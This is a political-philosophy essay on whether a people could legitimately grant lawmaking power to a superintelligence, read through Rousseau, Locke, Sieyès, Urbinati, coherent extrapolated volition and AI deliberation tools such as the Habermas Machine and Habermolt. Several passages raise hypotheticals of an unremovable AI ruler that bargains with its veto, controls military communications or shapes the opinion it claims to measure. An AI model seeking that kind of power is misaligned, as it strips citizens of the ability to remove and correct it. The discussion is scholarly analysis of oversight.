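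People have long compared personal and political self-binding. Elster's chapter on constitutions, also called *Ulysses Unbound*, quotes Spinoza's praise for the Persians, whose kings could not repeal an established law. Spinoza's evidence is the sixth chapter of the Book of Daniel, which is a strange story to choose. King Darius signs a decree that his officials have designed as a trap for Daniel, then spends the day trying to save him. Because the law cannot change, Darius has to throw Daniel to the lions, and Daniel survives only because an angel intervenes.

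### Rules that help a people decide

The American political theorist Stephen Holmes put Rousseau's sentence about the will at the head of his essay *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988) and argued against it. In *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (2009), the Hungarian philosopher János Kis summarizes Holmes's argument that a crowd cannot decide anything together until it has settled on a procedure, and cannot get far if the procedure is always open to challenge. On this view, people who write a constitution help later generations to act by making some rules hard to change. St. John's *Passions and Constraint*, a review of Holmes's later book, describes the same idea, that a democracy has to restrict its own authority to protect the deliberation it depends on.

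Holmes is right that a people can't do without such rules, and this counts against Rousseau's claim in its broadest form. But it doesn't support the referendum. A rule that nobody may cancel an election keeps the people able to decide, whereas giving a superintelligence the final decision on every law, for ever, leaves them with a procedure but nothing to decide.

According to Kis, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has two objections to treating constitutions as self-binding. Both apply with more force to the referendum. The first is that Ulysses is one man, whereas citizens disagree with each other in good faith. If this year's majority differs from the majority of forty years ago, opinion has shifted, and there is no reason to think the old majority was sane and the new one is not. A passing panic is a real danger, but a compulsory delay before the final vote would deal with it. The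 second objection is that Ulysses's crew simply followed an order, while judges who apply abstract principles have to use their own judgement. The superintelligence in the referendum would not even have principles to apply. It would be told to govern as it thought best and never to release the people from its rule.

Kis replies that people can have good reason to bind themselves even if nobody expects to lose self-control, because some procedures are more likely than others to produce correct decisions. He uses this to defend parliaments against Rousseau's preference for direct votes. One vote among millions almost never decides the result, so most citizens have little reason to study the question. Members of parliament have the time, the staff and a realistic chance of affecting the outcome.

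An advocate of superintelligent rule could use this argument almost unchanged, since a superintelligence would be far better informed than any member of parliament. But Kis adds the condition that whoever authorizes another to bind him must keep that agent under adequate control. A community therefore governs itself only if its citizens "rule their officials, in the final analysis", a phrase he takes from Ronald Dworkin. A superintelligence that no vote could remove would fail this condition.

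### Unamendable clauses in Germany and unanimous laws in Poland

Article 79(3) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, appears to do what Rousseau thought impossible. The constitution's drafters remembered how the Reichstag had voted democracy away. The article forbids any amendment, even one parliament passes unanimously, that affects certain principles, including human dignity, the division of the country into federal states, and the rule that all state authority comes from the people.

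But Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law limits the amendments that the two chambers of parliament can make. This is a written version of Locke's limit on delegates, and Rousseau has no objection to it. Under Article 146, the Basic Law will lapse when a constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect. German lawyers disagree about whether that constitution could drop the principles that Article 79(3) protects. If it could not, the clause would bind the people itself, and Rousseau would have to call it void, even though it protects human dignity. Many readers will find that the least attractive result of his theory. His only reply could be that the clause has lasted because Germans have continued to want it.

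In 2009 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reviewed the Lisbon Treaty, which reorganized the European Union, and held that only the German people, by a direct decision, could give up the country's sovereignty to join a European federal state. Germany's institutions could not do so for them. A parliament that wanted to install a superintelligence would meet the same obstacle. The judgment seems to leave the people free to install one by referendum, but Rousseau denies that they can. Germans who joined a European federation, however, would become citizens of a larger people and vote on its laws, while under the superintelligence they would not vote on laws at all.

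Rousseau himself came close to supporting entrenched laws. In *Considerations on the Government of Poland* (early 1770s), he proposed keeping the *liberum veto*, the right of a single deputy to block the decisions of the Polish parliament, for fundamental laws only. Parliament would then need unanimity both to adopt such a law and to repeal it. He wrote that irrevocable laws are contrary to the nature of a political body, but that it is reasonable to require the same formalities for repealing a law as for making it. He called this "the only chain with which we can bind the future".

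Schwartzberg (2003), in *Rousseau on Fundamental Law*, argues that fundamental laws do not restrain Rousseau's sovereign, because they help to constitute it or improve how it works. This is convincing for a rule about who may vote, but less so for the unanimity rule, under which one deputy could preserve a law that everyone else wanted to repeal. Rousseau saw this danger, and would have liked any deputy who blocked a nearly unanimous decision to stand trial six months later and receive either a death sentence or public honours for life. He admitted that no modern state would adopt the idea.

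Under the Polish rule, a superintelligence that took office with four-fifths of the vote could be removed only by the same share, so it would stay even if 79 per cent of citizens wanted it gone. Rousseau could accept this in principle, because the people could still reverse its decision, but the higher the threshold, the closer the grant comes to the permanent one he rejects.

### What Rousseau forbids and Locke allows

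Rousseau's claim that a people cannot hand over its will is wrong as a matter of logic, because a people can promise to obey, and a sovereign can use its power to end that power without contradiction. The claim still holds as one about legitimacy for anyone who accepts that a law binds citizens only while they could, as a body, decide otherwise.

That premise is a version of what Kaufman calls voluntarism. The case for it is that it explains how someone can obey a law and still be free. A citizen who lost the vote on a tax can regard it as a decision of a body she belongs to, and can campaign to reverse it. She can't say the same of a tax imposed by a superintelligence that her grandparents voted into power. Their consent may show that the superintelligence did not seize power, but it does not make her free. People who care more about good government than about this kind of freedom have less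 reason to accept the premise.

For those who do accept it, Rousseau forbids grants that Locke permits. A superintelligence with permanent authority over some laws would pass Locke's tests if an elected assembly approved its taxes, independent courts heard complaints against it, and the people could remove it for abusing its trust. Rousseau would still reject it, even if it governed perfectly, because the people would have alienated part of their power to make laws.

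Locke lets a people remove its rulers only for a breach of trust. Rousseau regards rulers as officers whom the people can appoint and dismiss "when it likes", and he considers even a hereditary government provisional. He advises against changing an established government unless it has become incompatible with the public good, but he calls this a maxim of policy, not a rule of right. A clause protecting a well-behaved superintelligence from dismissal might be valid for Locke but would be void for Rousseau.

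Locke and Rousseau therefore tend to rank the milder versions of the referendum in opposite orders. Locke objects more to the revocable version because it gives the superintelligence unlimited power, while Rousseau objects more to the limited version because it is permanent. Rousseau told the Poles that an elected king with absolute powers would be better than a hereditary king with almost none. He reasoned that a royal family could pursue one policy for generations and wear down every legal limit, while each election gave the nation an interval to recover its rights. A superintelligence with permanent authority over weapons and epidemics would never leave such an interval. Rousseau's argument about the will therefore rules out the limited version, but it could allow the revocable one if the people remained able to reject the superintelligence's laws and to dismiss it.

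## Rousseau: what a people may delegate

Rousseau lets a people entrust others with punishing criminals, commanding armies and running the entire daily administration, but not with making its laws. His reason is the representation argument, which rules out delegating lawmaking even for a few years, whereas the will argument was mainly a reason against giving it up permanently.

It appears in *Deputies or Representatives*, a chapter of *The Social Contract*, and has four steps:

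1. Sovereignty consists in the general will, which a people expresses by making laws.
2. Nobody can represent a will. Someone else's will is either the same as mine or a different one, and there is nothing in between.
3. The people's deputies are therefore only its stewards, and they cannot settle anything finally.
4. A law that the people has not ratified in person is no law at all.

Rousseau concludes that the English are free only while they are electing a parliament and become slaves as soon as they have elected it.

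Most of the argument depends on the second step. Suppose a man sends his sister to an auction to buy a particular painting, up to a price he has set. If she buys it, she has carried out his decision. If he tells her to buy whatever she likes, the choice is hers, even though he has to pay and may be delighted with what she brings home. A parliament that makes laws as it thinks best is like the sister when she can buy whatever she likes.

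Under the rule in *Deputies or Representatives*, a superintelligence's laws would have no force until the citizens had voted for them. This rule is stricter than Rousseau's concession, in the chapter on inalienability, that a free people's silence can count as consent. The two passages are hard to reconcile unless the concession covers only the orders a government gives to carry out existing laws.

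### Laws and particular decisions

How much the people must keep for itself depends on what counts as a law. For Rousseau, a law is a rule that the whole people makes for the whole people. The people can use a law to create privileges but not to decide who gets them, and to set up a hereditary monarchy but not to choose the royal family. Decisions about particular people and events belong to the government, the body that the sovereign commissions to carry out its laws.

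By this definition, a vote to put a particular superintelligence in office is not a law. Rousseau discusses the same difficulty in *The Institution of Government*, where he asks how a people can appoint its first rulers when appointing someone is an act of government and no government exists yet. He answers that the people first passes a law fixing the form of government, then briefly becomes a democratic government and names the officers. He compares this to the House of Commons, which sometimes turns itself into a committee and then reports back to itself.

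Under Rousseau's theory, the people would have to decide what an AI may do in government before choosing a system to do it, and in a separate vote. Replacing that system later would be an ordinary act of government, which the people could leave to officials under a law that set the qualifications. The AI would only carry out laws, so it would matter less who chose its replacement than under Locke's theory, where a ruling AI would make the laws.

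The distinction could also allow a superintelligence to rule without changing any law, through millions of separate decisions about building permits, school places and prison sentences. But Rousseau holds that a government's will should be nothing but the law, and that the state begins to dissolve when the government acts on its own authority. Each decision would therefore have to apply a law that the people had made. A law telling the AI to promote the general welfare would meet this condition only in name, because almost any decision could count as applying it.

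### Government as a commission

Rousseau explains the relation between a people and its government by comparing it to walking, which takes both the will to walk and the strength to do it. A paralysed man who wants to run stays where he is, and so does a fit man who doesn't want to. In a state, the people supplies the will and the government supplies the strength.

A government therefore holds "simply and solely a commission", which the sovereign can limit, change or take back at pleasure. Rousseau denies that there is any contract between the sovereign and the government. The sovereign acts only through laws, which must be general, so it could not make a contract with particular rulers. Officials take up their posts as part of their duty as citizens and have no right to argue about the conditions. So a developer could not demand a guaranteed thirty-year term before letting its AI system govern.

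Within these limits, the commission can be very wide. In *The Right of Life and Death*, Rousseau says that condemning a criminal is a particular act, which the sovereign cannot perform itself but can give others the right to perform. An AI could therefore judge even capital cases if the people's laws provided for it. It could also run the ministries and the army. Many people who approve of parliaments would not want to give a machine this much power.

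But Rousseau expected every government to turn against the people eventually. He describes three wills in each official: his private will, the will he shares with his colleagues, and the general will. In a good state the general will would be the strongest, but by nature it is the weakest. When one man holds the whole government, his private will and the government's will are the same, which makes the government as energetic as possible and leaves nothing inside it to resist him. A single superintelligence in charge of the administration would be this kind of government.

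A superintelligence might differ from a king in having no private will. Rousseau thought that a government needs some will to preserve itself in order to function, but should always be ready to sacrifice itself to the people. He found it hard to see how to arrange this. An AI that worked hard at its job and did not mind losing it would in this respect be a better government than any he knew. The people would still need a way to find out whether it minded.

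### The two questions

Rousseau wanted the people to hold assemblies at fixed intervals and to open each one with two votes, one on whether to keep the form of government and one on whether to keep those who run it.

Keeping these votes separate matters because some citizens might be glad to have an AI administer the country but distrust the system now doing it, while others might think the system excellent and still want people to do the job. A single vote for or against the present arrangement would force both groups to give a misleading answer. The revocable version of the referendum provides only for that single vote and does not specify when it will happen. Under Rousseau's plan, nobody would have to start a campaign or collect signatures to get a vote.

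Rousseau gives no exact interval between assemblies of the people, but says that the stronger the government is, the more often the sovereign should show itself. A superintelligence would be the strongest government in history, so by his principle a vote every four or five years would probably be too infrequent.

Rousseau adds that the government's authority and executive power are suspended while the people is assembled. A country whose AI ran the hospitals could not follow this literally, but it could suspend the AI's authority over the election, the count and the police during the vote, and have people run some other services. This would also regularly test effective revocability. If the country could not manage for a week this way, its citizens would learn before they voted that they were not really free to say no.

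### The lawgiver, the tribunate and the dictator

Rousseau describes three special offices outside the ordinary government. Each has great influence, and none may make laws.

The lawgiver drafts a new state's institutions. Rousseau writes that finding the best rules for a nation would take a "superior intelligence beholding all the passions of men without experiencing any of them". It would know human nature thoroughly without sharing it, and would be willing to concern itself with our happiness even though its own did not depend on ours. He thought only gods would meet this description, but it is close to what supporters of superintelligent rule hope to build.

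Rousseau lets the lawgiver draft laws but not enact them or govern. The right to enact laws belongs to the people, who cannot give it up "even if it wishes", because nobody can be sure that one person's proposal agrees with the general will until the people has voted on it freely. Rousseau also thinks that a lawgiver who governed would write laws that served his own passions. He cites Lycurgus, who gave up the throne before giving Sparta its laws, and the many Greek cities that had foreigners draft theirs. The decemvirs, who drafted Rome's laws while also ruling the city, became tyrants. On this view, an AI could draft a whole legal code for the citizens to accept or reject, but a different system, or human officials, should administer it.

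Rousseau's requirement of a free vote is worth keeping, but his tolerance of pious fraud by lawgivers undermines it. He admits that ordinary people would not understand the lawgiver's reasons, and he describes with some admiration how founders of nations claimed that their laws came from the gods. People who vote for a code because they believe a god wrote it have not judged the code. The same would be true of citizens who approved an AI's code only because the AI was much cleverer than they were.

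The tribunate protects the laws. Rousseau's examples are the tribunes in Rome, the ephors in Sparta and the Council of Ten in Venice. The tribunate has no share in making or executing laws, but it can prevent anything from being done. An AI with this office could veto a weapons programme or a dangerous experiment but could not start one. This is the nearest Rousseau comes to accepting the limited version of the referendum, though he would let the people abolish the office and would not let it sit permanently.

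He recommends that second change because tribunates had tended to grow into tyrannies. If the law suspends the office at intervals, each new tribune starts with only the powers the law gives him, not those his predecessor had acquired. He says no government had tried this. The danger with an AI is that, if it could block everything, it could also bargain by withholding its veto only from a government that did what it wanted. The prince of Liechtenstein, whose office is not suspended at intervals, can already win concessions by threatening a veto.

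Rousseau's dictator deals with emergencies that threaten the country's existence. If the government only needs to act faster, one or two of its members receive extra power and the laws stay in force. If the laws would prevent an effective response, a single ruler may briefly suspend all of them, along with the sovereign's authority. He "can do anything, except make laws". His term must be very short, and nobody may extend it. Roman dictators held office for six months, and most of them resigned early. On these terms, an AI could manage the response to an epidemic for three months, closing borders and taking over hospitals, and its orders would lapse when its term ended.

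Rousseau's reasoning about dictatorship does not extend to a permanent emergency, which supporters of permanent superintelligent rule might say exists because people will always be able to make dangerous weapons. He allows the dictatorship because the crises that call for it soon either destroy the state or pass, and he says that after the danger has passed a dictator is either idle or a tyrant. A danger that will last for centuries leaves time to make laws about it. He also warns that usurpers choose or create troubled times, when frightened people will accept laws they would reject if they were calm. A referendum on a superintelligence during a panic would therefore be suspect, even if the votes were counted honestly.

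Rousseau underestimated the danger of dictators in one respect. He thought a Roman dictator could never endanger public liberty, because the city was weak and military power lay with armies far away. An AI ruler that ran the army's communications would hold both the dictator's office and military power.

### Whether the argument condemns every parliament

An argument that rules out a superintelligence only by ruling out every parliament will persuade few people. Almost everyone in a democracy obeys laws they never voted on, and few think of themselves as slaves. They could reasonably answer that the House of Commons makes valid laws even though it is not the people either.

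Rousseau accepted part of this objection. He doubted that a modern people could keep exercising its sovereignty unless its state was very small. He also admitted that Greek citizens had time for their assemblies because slaves did their work, and that liberty might not be possible without slavery, although he denied that slavery was legitimate. A superintelligence might make it more practical for citizens to make their own laws, even though it also tempts them to stop. If machines did most of the work, citizens would have time to study bills, and they could vote without gathering in one place.

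Rousseau conceded much more in *Considerations on the Government of Poland*, written at the request of a Polish political leader. The Great Thinkers' *The Government of Poland*, a short web guide to the book, describes it as his attempt to apply the abstract principles of *The Social Contract* to concrete political problems. In the book, he accepts that the people of a large state can make laws only through deputies. Deputies are harder to deceive than an assembly of all the citizens, but they are easy to corrupt. He thinks corruption is worse, because one can enlighten people who are mistaken but not restrain people who are for sale.

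Rousseau proposes two remedies. The first is to hold frequent elections and make it hard for the same deputies to be re-elected, so that bribing them costs more. He had noticed that the English court could not afford to buy a parliament every year but found it worthwhile to buy one for seven years. The second is to bind deputies by instructions, which the nobles of each district would debate and approve in their local assembly, keeping a signed copy. When the deputy came home, he would have to account to the assembly for everything he had done. It could bar him from ever standing again or, if he had betrayed it, have him beheaded.

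Urbinati (2012), in *Rousseau on the Risks of Representing the Sovereign*, reads Rousseau as holding that a people can delegate its will but not have it represented, because representation entails alienation. On this reading, the Polish plan looks less like a retreat, since a deputy with instructions carries his district's will rather than replacing it with his own. It is still a retreat because citizens no longer ratify laws in person, a district must obey a law even if it told its deputy to vote against it, and a deputy may use his own judgement on questions his instructions do not cover.

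An AI might make an excellent deputy of this kind. It would be hard to deceive, nobody could bribe it with money or a title, and it could follow a thousand pages of instructions without forgetting any. Its developer might still corrupt it, and the threat of electoral defeat or execution would probably not restrain it. But the referendum described at the start does not create such a deputy, because it gives the superintelligence no instructions. Almost everything it decided would fall under Rousseau's exception for questions nobody had foreseen.

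### Sieyès and the letter to Bordeaux

Emmanuel Joseph Sieyès, a clergyman who became a leading politician of the French Revolution, argued that people gain freedom by having others act for them in as many matters as possible. In a July 1795 speech to the National Convention, printed in the collection *Emmanuel Joseph Sieyès* (2014), he said that "everything is representation" in society. Many of his contemporaries believed that a people should delegate only the powers it cannot exercise itself. Sieyès answered that one might as well tell citizens with a letter for Bordeaux that they would be freer if they carried it there themselves.

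He had given the reason in an essay of 1793. Liberty includes the ability to get what one needs as well as independence from others. Two men caught in a thunderstorm see an open attic and a ladder. One climbs up and is dry, while the other stays out in the rain because he does not want to depend on the ladder.

The letter is a poor example because the citizen writes it and the postman only delivers it. Rousseau calls this kind of task execution, and he readily allowed a people to delegate it. A parliament, unlike the postman, also decides what the message will be. The ladder example has a similar defect, because a ladder helps the man reach the attic but does not decide that he should go there.

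Sieyès has a better objection, which his editors, Oliver Lembcke and Florian Weber, explain in their introduction. He thought that only individuals have wills, and that a nation's many wills become one decision only through institutions that represent them. If he is right, a parliament had no already formed general will to replace, and the first step of Rousseau's argument fails. The objection is hard to answer for a large country, where most citizens have no view about most bills until somebody drafts and debates them.

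Sieyès argued that people become freer with each task they hand over, but in the same speech he rejected a conclusion that supporters of superintelligent rule might draw, that people would be freest if they handed every task to the ablest agent. He said that having many representatives for different tasks increases a person's liberty, while uniting the tasks in one representative reduces it. A man who gave all his powers to a single agent would completely alienate his own person. Sieyès also denied that a people has unlimited power to give. Citizens pool only as much power as it takes to uphold each person's rights and duties, and he called unlimited power "a political monster". Locke limits what a people can give for a similar reason.

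His plan for France followed from this. One body would put forward the people's needs, and the government would put forward its own. A legislature would decide between their proposals but could make none itself, and a constitutional jury would judge complaints that any of them had broken the constitution. He compared these bodies to the trades that build a house. Voters would replace some of their representatives every year. A country could give such tasks to several AIs, but if they were all copies of one model, it would still have only one representative.

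Sieyès failed to follow his own advice. Although he understood the danger of a single representative as well as anyone in France, he conspired with Napoleon in 1799 and helped him into power, mistaking him for the guardian of the Revolution. He also drew up a constitution in which a small college, rather than the voters, would choose the members of parliament.

### Influence between elections

Urbinati herself criticizes the second step, that another's will is either the same as mine or different. In her book *Representative Democracy* (2006), she argues that people see representation and democracy as incompatible only if they identify politics with physical presence and an immediate act of will. She grounds representation in political judgement, which citizens keep exercising after they vote. Their ideas and speech connect them to lawmaking institutions, which they can influence to a greater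 or lesser degree.

This fits working democracies better than Rousseau's remark about the English does. A government that proposes an unpopular tax may face petitions, hostile newspapers and a revolt among its own members, and then drop the tax without an election. Its voters did not make that decision, but it would be odd to call them slaves.

A superintelligence could take part in this exchange, in some ways better than members of parliament. It could read every petition, answer each one and explain its reasons at whatever length a citizen wanted. But members of parliament listen partly because they need votes. If no vote could remove the superintelligence, citizens would have only as much influence as it chose to allow them, and it could stop listening at any time. Urbinati's defence of parliaments therefore does not support the permanent referendum, but it could support a revocable grant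 to the extent that citizens could actually revoke it.

### What remains if parliaments are legitimate

Anyone who accepts elected parliaments has to give up Rousseau's rule that citizens must ratify every law in person. Suppose a country elected an AI as its only legislature for four years, from several candidates, and human officials ran the next election. Rousseau would call the AI's laws void, but he would say the same of the laws of Britain or France. Someone who accepts those countries' parliaments therefore can't reject the AI legislature just because the lawmaker is not the people.

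The usual defences of parliaments, however, do not cover every elected lawmaker, because they assume that voters replace their representatives at regular intervals. Neither the permanent referendum nor the limited version allows this. The limited version comes closer to dividing power as Sieyès wanted, since it delegates only some lawmaking. The revocable version comes closer to allowing regular replacement, but it gives all lawmaking to a single agent, which Sieyès thought was how people lose their liberty.

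The AI elected for four years is the hardest case. Voters could replace it on a fixed date, but it would have no opposition within the legislature. Members of a parliament compete for office, so the losing side has every reason to tell voters what is wrong with a law. A country could elect several AIs from rival developers, or keep a human assembly with the power to reject bills. Either arrangement would be much closer to an ordinary parliament, and the representation argument alone would give little reason to forbid it.

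Switzerland has a parliament but keeps part of what Rousseau wanted. Most federal laws its parliament passes take effect unless 50,000 citizens demand a referendum within 100 days. The same rule could give citizens a real chance to object to an AI's laws, if there were few enough for them to read.

Popular sovereignty under a superintelligence would also depend on citizens following public affairs. Before his argument about wills in *Deputies or Representatives*, Rousseau complains that citizens who are busy making money first pay soldiers to fight for them, then send deputies to decide for them, and finally lose interest in what the deputies do. He thought a state was as good as lost once people said of its affairs, "What does it matter to me?" He seems to have exaggerated, since most citizens in many large countries still vote. But a superintelligence that governed well would give citizens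 less reason to follow what it does than any parliament has, and if they stopped reading the laws, a right to demand a referendum would be of little use to them.

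## Whether an AI could speak for the people's will

Rousseau's argument about the will assumes that a superintelligence's will would not be the people's own. But one could reply from *The Social Contract* itself, where Rousseau holds that the general will is always right, though the people often misjudge what it is. He calls them a "blind multitude" that rarely knows what is good for it.

Rousseau treats voting as a way of discovering a fact. Citizens who vote on a law are supposed to say whether it agrees with the general will, not whether they like it. A citizen who loses the vote learns that he was mistaken about the general will. Rousseau adds that if this citizen's opinion had won, he would have got the opposite of what he really willed and would not have been free.

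A supporter of superintelligent rule could build on this as follows:

1. The general will is a fact about the citizens' common good, and citizens often get it wrong.
2. A vote is only a way of estimating it.
3. A superintelligence could estimate it more reliably.
4. A citizen who obeys the general will obeys himself.
5. Citizens who obey the superintelligence therefore obey themselves, and have not handed their will to anyone.

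If this reasoning holds, the will argument does not rule out rule by any superintelligence that reads the general will correctly. Such a machine could also do more than Rousseau's lawgiver, who may only propose laws.

### The general will and the will of all

Rousseau distinguishes the general will from the will of all, which is just the sum of what people want for themselves. Suppose three villages in a valley have 110, 100 and 90 voters and share a grant that will pay for either a sports hall in one village or a flood wall that protects all three. Every voter likes a hall in his own village best, the wall second, and a hall in another village least.

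If each voter names his favourite, the largest village gets its hall with 110 votes, and the wall gets none. Yet in a straight choice between the wall and that hall, the wall would win by 190 votes to 110, and it would beat the other two halls by more. Rousseau advises taking away the "pluses and minuses" that cancel one another. Each village wants its own hall and the other two oppose it, so these wishes cancel out and the wall remains.

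In Rousseau's terms, the villagers answered the wrong question, because they said what would benefit their own village when they should have considered the whole valley. He blames factions for much of this mistake. When people vote in blocs, he says, there are only as many votes as blocs, so the valley has only three.

A ballot on which voters ranked all four projects could reveal their shared preference without a superintelligence. But if nobody in the valley knows that the river is about to flood, the wall is nobody's second choice, and no method of counting votes will select it. A superintelligence that understood rivers would then know something about the villagers' common good that they did not. The second premise of the argument is most plausible in cases like this.

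### Coherent extrapolated volition

An early AI safety proposal has much in common with the general will. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster", were more like the people they wished to be, and had developed further together. The superintelligence should act only where the wishes of these improved people agree.

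Yudkowsky explains the idea with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky distinguishes this decision from Fred's volition, which is for box B because Fred would choose it if he knew where the diamond was, so handing him box A would not really help him.

The two ideas compare as follows:

| | General will | Coherent extrapolated volition |
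|---|---|---|
| Whose will it is | The citizens of one state | Everyone now alive |
| What it corrects for | Ignorance and private interest | Ignorance, hasty thinking, and wishes people would rather not have |
| What it can decide | Only rules that apply to everyone | Anything on which the corrected wishes agree |
| How much agreement it needs | A majority, and a larger one for graver questions | No fixed number, because strong wishes can outweigh weak ones |
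| Who works it out | The citizens, by voting | An AI, by modelling people's minds |
| Whether people must obey it | Yes | No, because it has "no moral authority" |

Rousseau's general will and Yudkowsky's procedure treat private interest very differently. The general will cannot single out a minority for bad treatment, because Rousseau defines it as a will that applies to all. Yudkowsky's procedure removes a selfish wish only if the person would disown it on reflection. He admits that if 80 per cent of humanity remained selfish after reflection, they might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent. He would not add a bill of rights to prevent this, because that would impose the programmers' views on everyone. As a possible safeguard, he suggests a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and could refuse to let the AI proceed.

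The last row of the table is an even bigger problem for supporters of superintelligent rule. Yudkowsky does not think anyone has a duty to agree with the AI's conclusions. He wanted the procedure to give people time to grow up, and expected direct voting to replace it as their decisions came closer to their volitions. The claim that citizens who obey the machine are obeying themselves is therefore much stronger than his.

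He also saw how people could abuse the idea. He wrote that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, no one should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition. He made an exception for a superintelligence, since it might predict Fred's volition far better than any politician. But Fred may have no way to tell whether a machine's prediction of his volition is correct.

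*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea on the reference website Arbital, presents it as an ideal for an AI that people already know how to direct at very complicated goals, not for the first superintelligence. On this account, the AI should leave a matter alone where people's corrected wishes differ. It should not decide what they put on their pizza, for example, but it should stop a rogue machine from killing everybody.

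How much an AI could decide on this basis depends on how far people's wishes would converge. *time to think about asi constitutions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the proposal makes strong assumptions about this. If informed people would still disagree about taxes, schools and abortion, the AI would have to leave most of politics to them. This would fit the limited referendum, which covers only weapons and epidemics, much better than a grant of final authority over all laws.

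### AI systems that draft common statements

Researchers have tested a more modest way of finding what a group wants. The Habermas Machine, a system named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, drafts statements for people who disagree. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), the system's developers, most of them at Google DeepMind, reported experiments with 5,734 participants. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review of AI tools for deliberation, dates the experiments to April and May 2023. The system used Chinchilla, a language model far weaker than those of 2026.

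*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI mediation system worked. The members of a small group each wrote a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafted many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system combined the predicted rankings as if they were votes in an election. The members then ranked the leading statements themselves, criticized the winner, and ranked revised versions. A round took about 15 minutes.

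More than 56 per cent of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Participants also rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups became less divided, which did not happen when people only shared their opinions. Tessler and colleagues report that the first statements weighted majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, but the revised statements gave minority views somewhat more weight than their numbers would.

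This is an achievement, though 56 per cent is a modest majority. It is also unclear whether the machine was searching for the general will, since it predicted which statements people would like, whatever their reasons. In the valley, it would probably have proposed the flood wall as everyone's second choice. But if no villager had known about the flood, no opinion would have mentioned it, and the machine would have had no basis for proposing a wall.

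*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the participants never dealt with each other directly. Rousseau might have thought this an advantage, because he believed that if well-informed citizens voted without communicating, they could not form factions and their decision would always be good. A philosopher of deliberation would like it less. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's objection that a system built to maximize agreement may conflict with deliberation, which Habermas himself did not think should aim at consensus.

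Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments at least wrote their own opinions and cast their own votes. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when AI agents do both. On the project's public website, an agent interviews its user, keeps notes on the user's views, and joins debates while the user is away. It writes an opinion in the user's name and ranks proposed statements. The site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions when the paper was written.

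Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone were more alike than opinions that followed an interview on the topic. The first group had an average similarity of 0.745 and the second 0.649, on a scale where identical texts score 1. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same words. The size of the gap is uncertain because only 33 opinions came from interviews. Still, Low and colleagues think the models' own views may have been replacing those of the users. Users could correct their agents at any time and got a weekly email inviting them to, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site ever revised one.

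That last figure counts against Rousseau's view that a free people's silence can be taken as consent. These users were free to object, but most of them probably never looked.

Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of turning a debate into a single statement. No method was best both at representing the participants and at being specific enough for a policymaker to act on. This finding is tentative because the judges were AI models, which disagreed sharply about some of the methods. But the tension between the two goals is familiar in politics. Nearly everyone wants safer roads, but a law has to set a speed limit, and wanting safer roads doesn't settle whether the limit should be 30 or 40.

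### Whether there is a will to find

The first premise of the argument treats the general will as a fact that exists before anyone votes. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue instead that a collective will is indeterminate, because people's preferences depend partly on how and when they are asked. Polls, elections and AI summaries can each give a reasonable account of what a people wants, but there is no determinate will to check these accounts against. They conclude that AI summaries should serve as compasses to help a people find its way, never as binding decisions.

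The valley example supports them up to a point. The same 300 voters, with the same preferences, choose a hall under one voting rule and the wall under another. The outcome of coherent extrapolated volition also depends on the rule for combining wishes. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts Thomas Cederborg's criticism of one such rule, under which people bargain over the future and a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if they fail to agree. If one person in a hundred wanted to create a hell for everybody else, the others might have to concede almost anything to avoid the risk of that person becoming dictator.

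Revel and Pénigaud's claim does not hold for every question. If a valley is going to flood, a flood wall is good for everyone who lives there, however the votes are counted. The collective will seems fairly determinate when people share an aim and disagree only about the facts, and much less so when they want different things. A superintelligence would be a great help with the first kind of question. For the second, it would need a rule for combining people's wishes, and it would have to choose that rule itself unless the people had already chosen one.

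A further difficulty arises if the AI also influences what people want. Tallent (2025), in *Rousseau's "General Will" and AI*, argues that AI controlled by a few large companies already erodes the general will. It puts public debate under private control, gives each person a separate experience, weakens personal and collective will, and risks a technological despotism. Tallent's remedies are public education about AI, online platforms for participation, and a say for citizens in decisions about the technology.

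These remedies would help keep the people's will independent of the machine that measures it. A superintelligence that supplied a country's news and conversation could predict public opinion very accurately, because it would have formed much of that opinion. Its predictions would therefore show very little about what the people would have wanted without its influence.

### Matching a will and having one

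Suppose these problems can be solved, and a superintelligence always knows what citizens would decide if they were well informed and thinking of the common good. Rousseau would have to reply that a law must come from the people's will and not merely match it.

Rousseau requires a vote partly because nobody can otherwise be sure that a proposal agrees with the general will. A machine with a long enough record of success might provide that assurance, and this reason would then lose much of its force. But he has a second reason, which does not depend on anyone being mistaken. He argues that people who are subject to laws ought to be their author, and that whatever a man commands on his own account "cannot be a law", whoever he is. He defines moral liberty as obedience to a law that we prescribe to ourselves.

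Marriage works in a similar way. If Ben proposed, Anna would certainly say yes, and her sister knows her well enough to predict it. The registrar still cannot marry the couple on the sister's word. A better prediction would not help, because the marriage is valid only if Anna actually says yes.

People sometimes act on what another person would want. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient who would surely agree if she were awake, but only because nobody can ask her. If she is awake, the surgeon has to ask, even when the answer is obvious. Yudkowsky describes his proposal as a kind of "emergency first aid", and the comparison with the unconscious patient is fair in an emergency that leaves no time for a vote, but it does not justify governing a people for decades when they can be asked.

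Yudkowsky calls a volition short-distance if the person would readily agree with it once it was explained, and long-distance if the person would find it incomprehensible. When the AI's conclusion is close to what citizens already think, the AI can explain it and let them vote, and little is lost by asking. But it is hard to see in what sense a conclusion is the citizens' will if it is so distant that they would reject it even after a full explanation.

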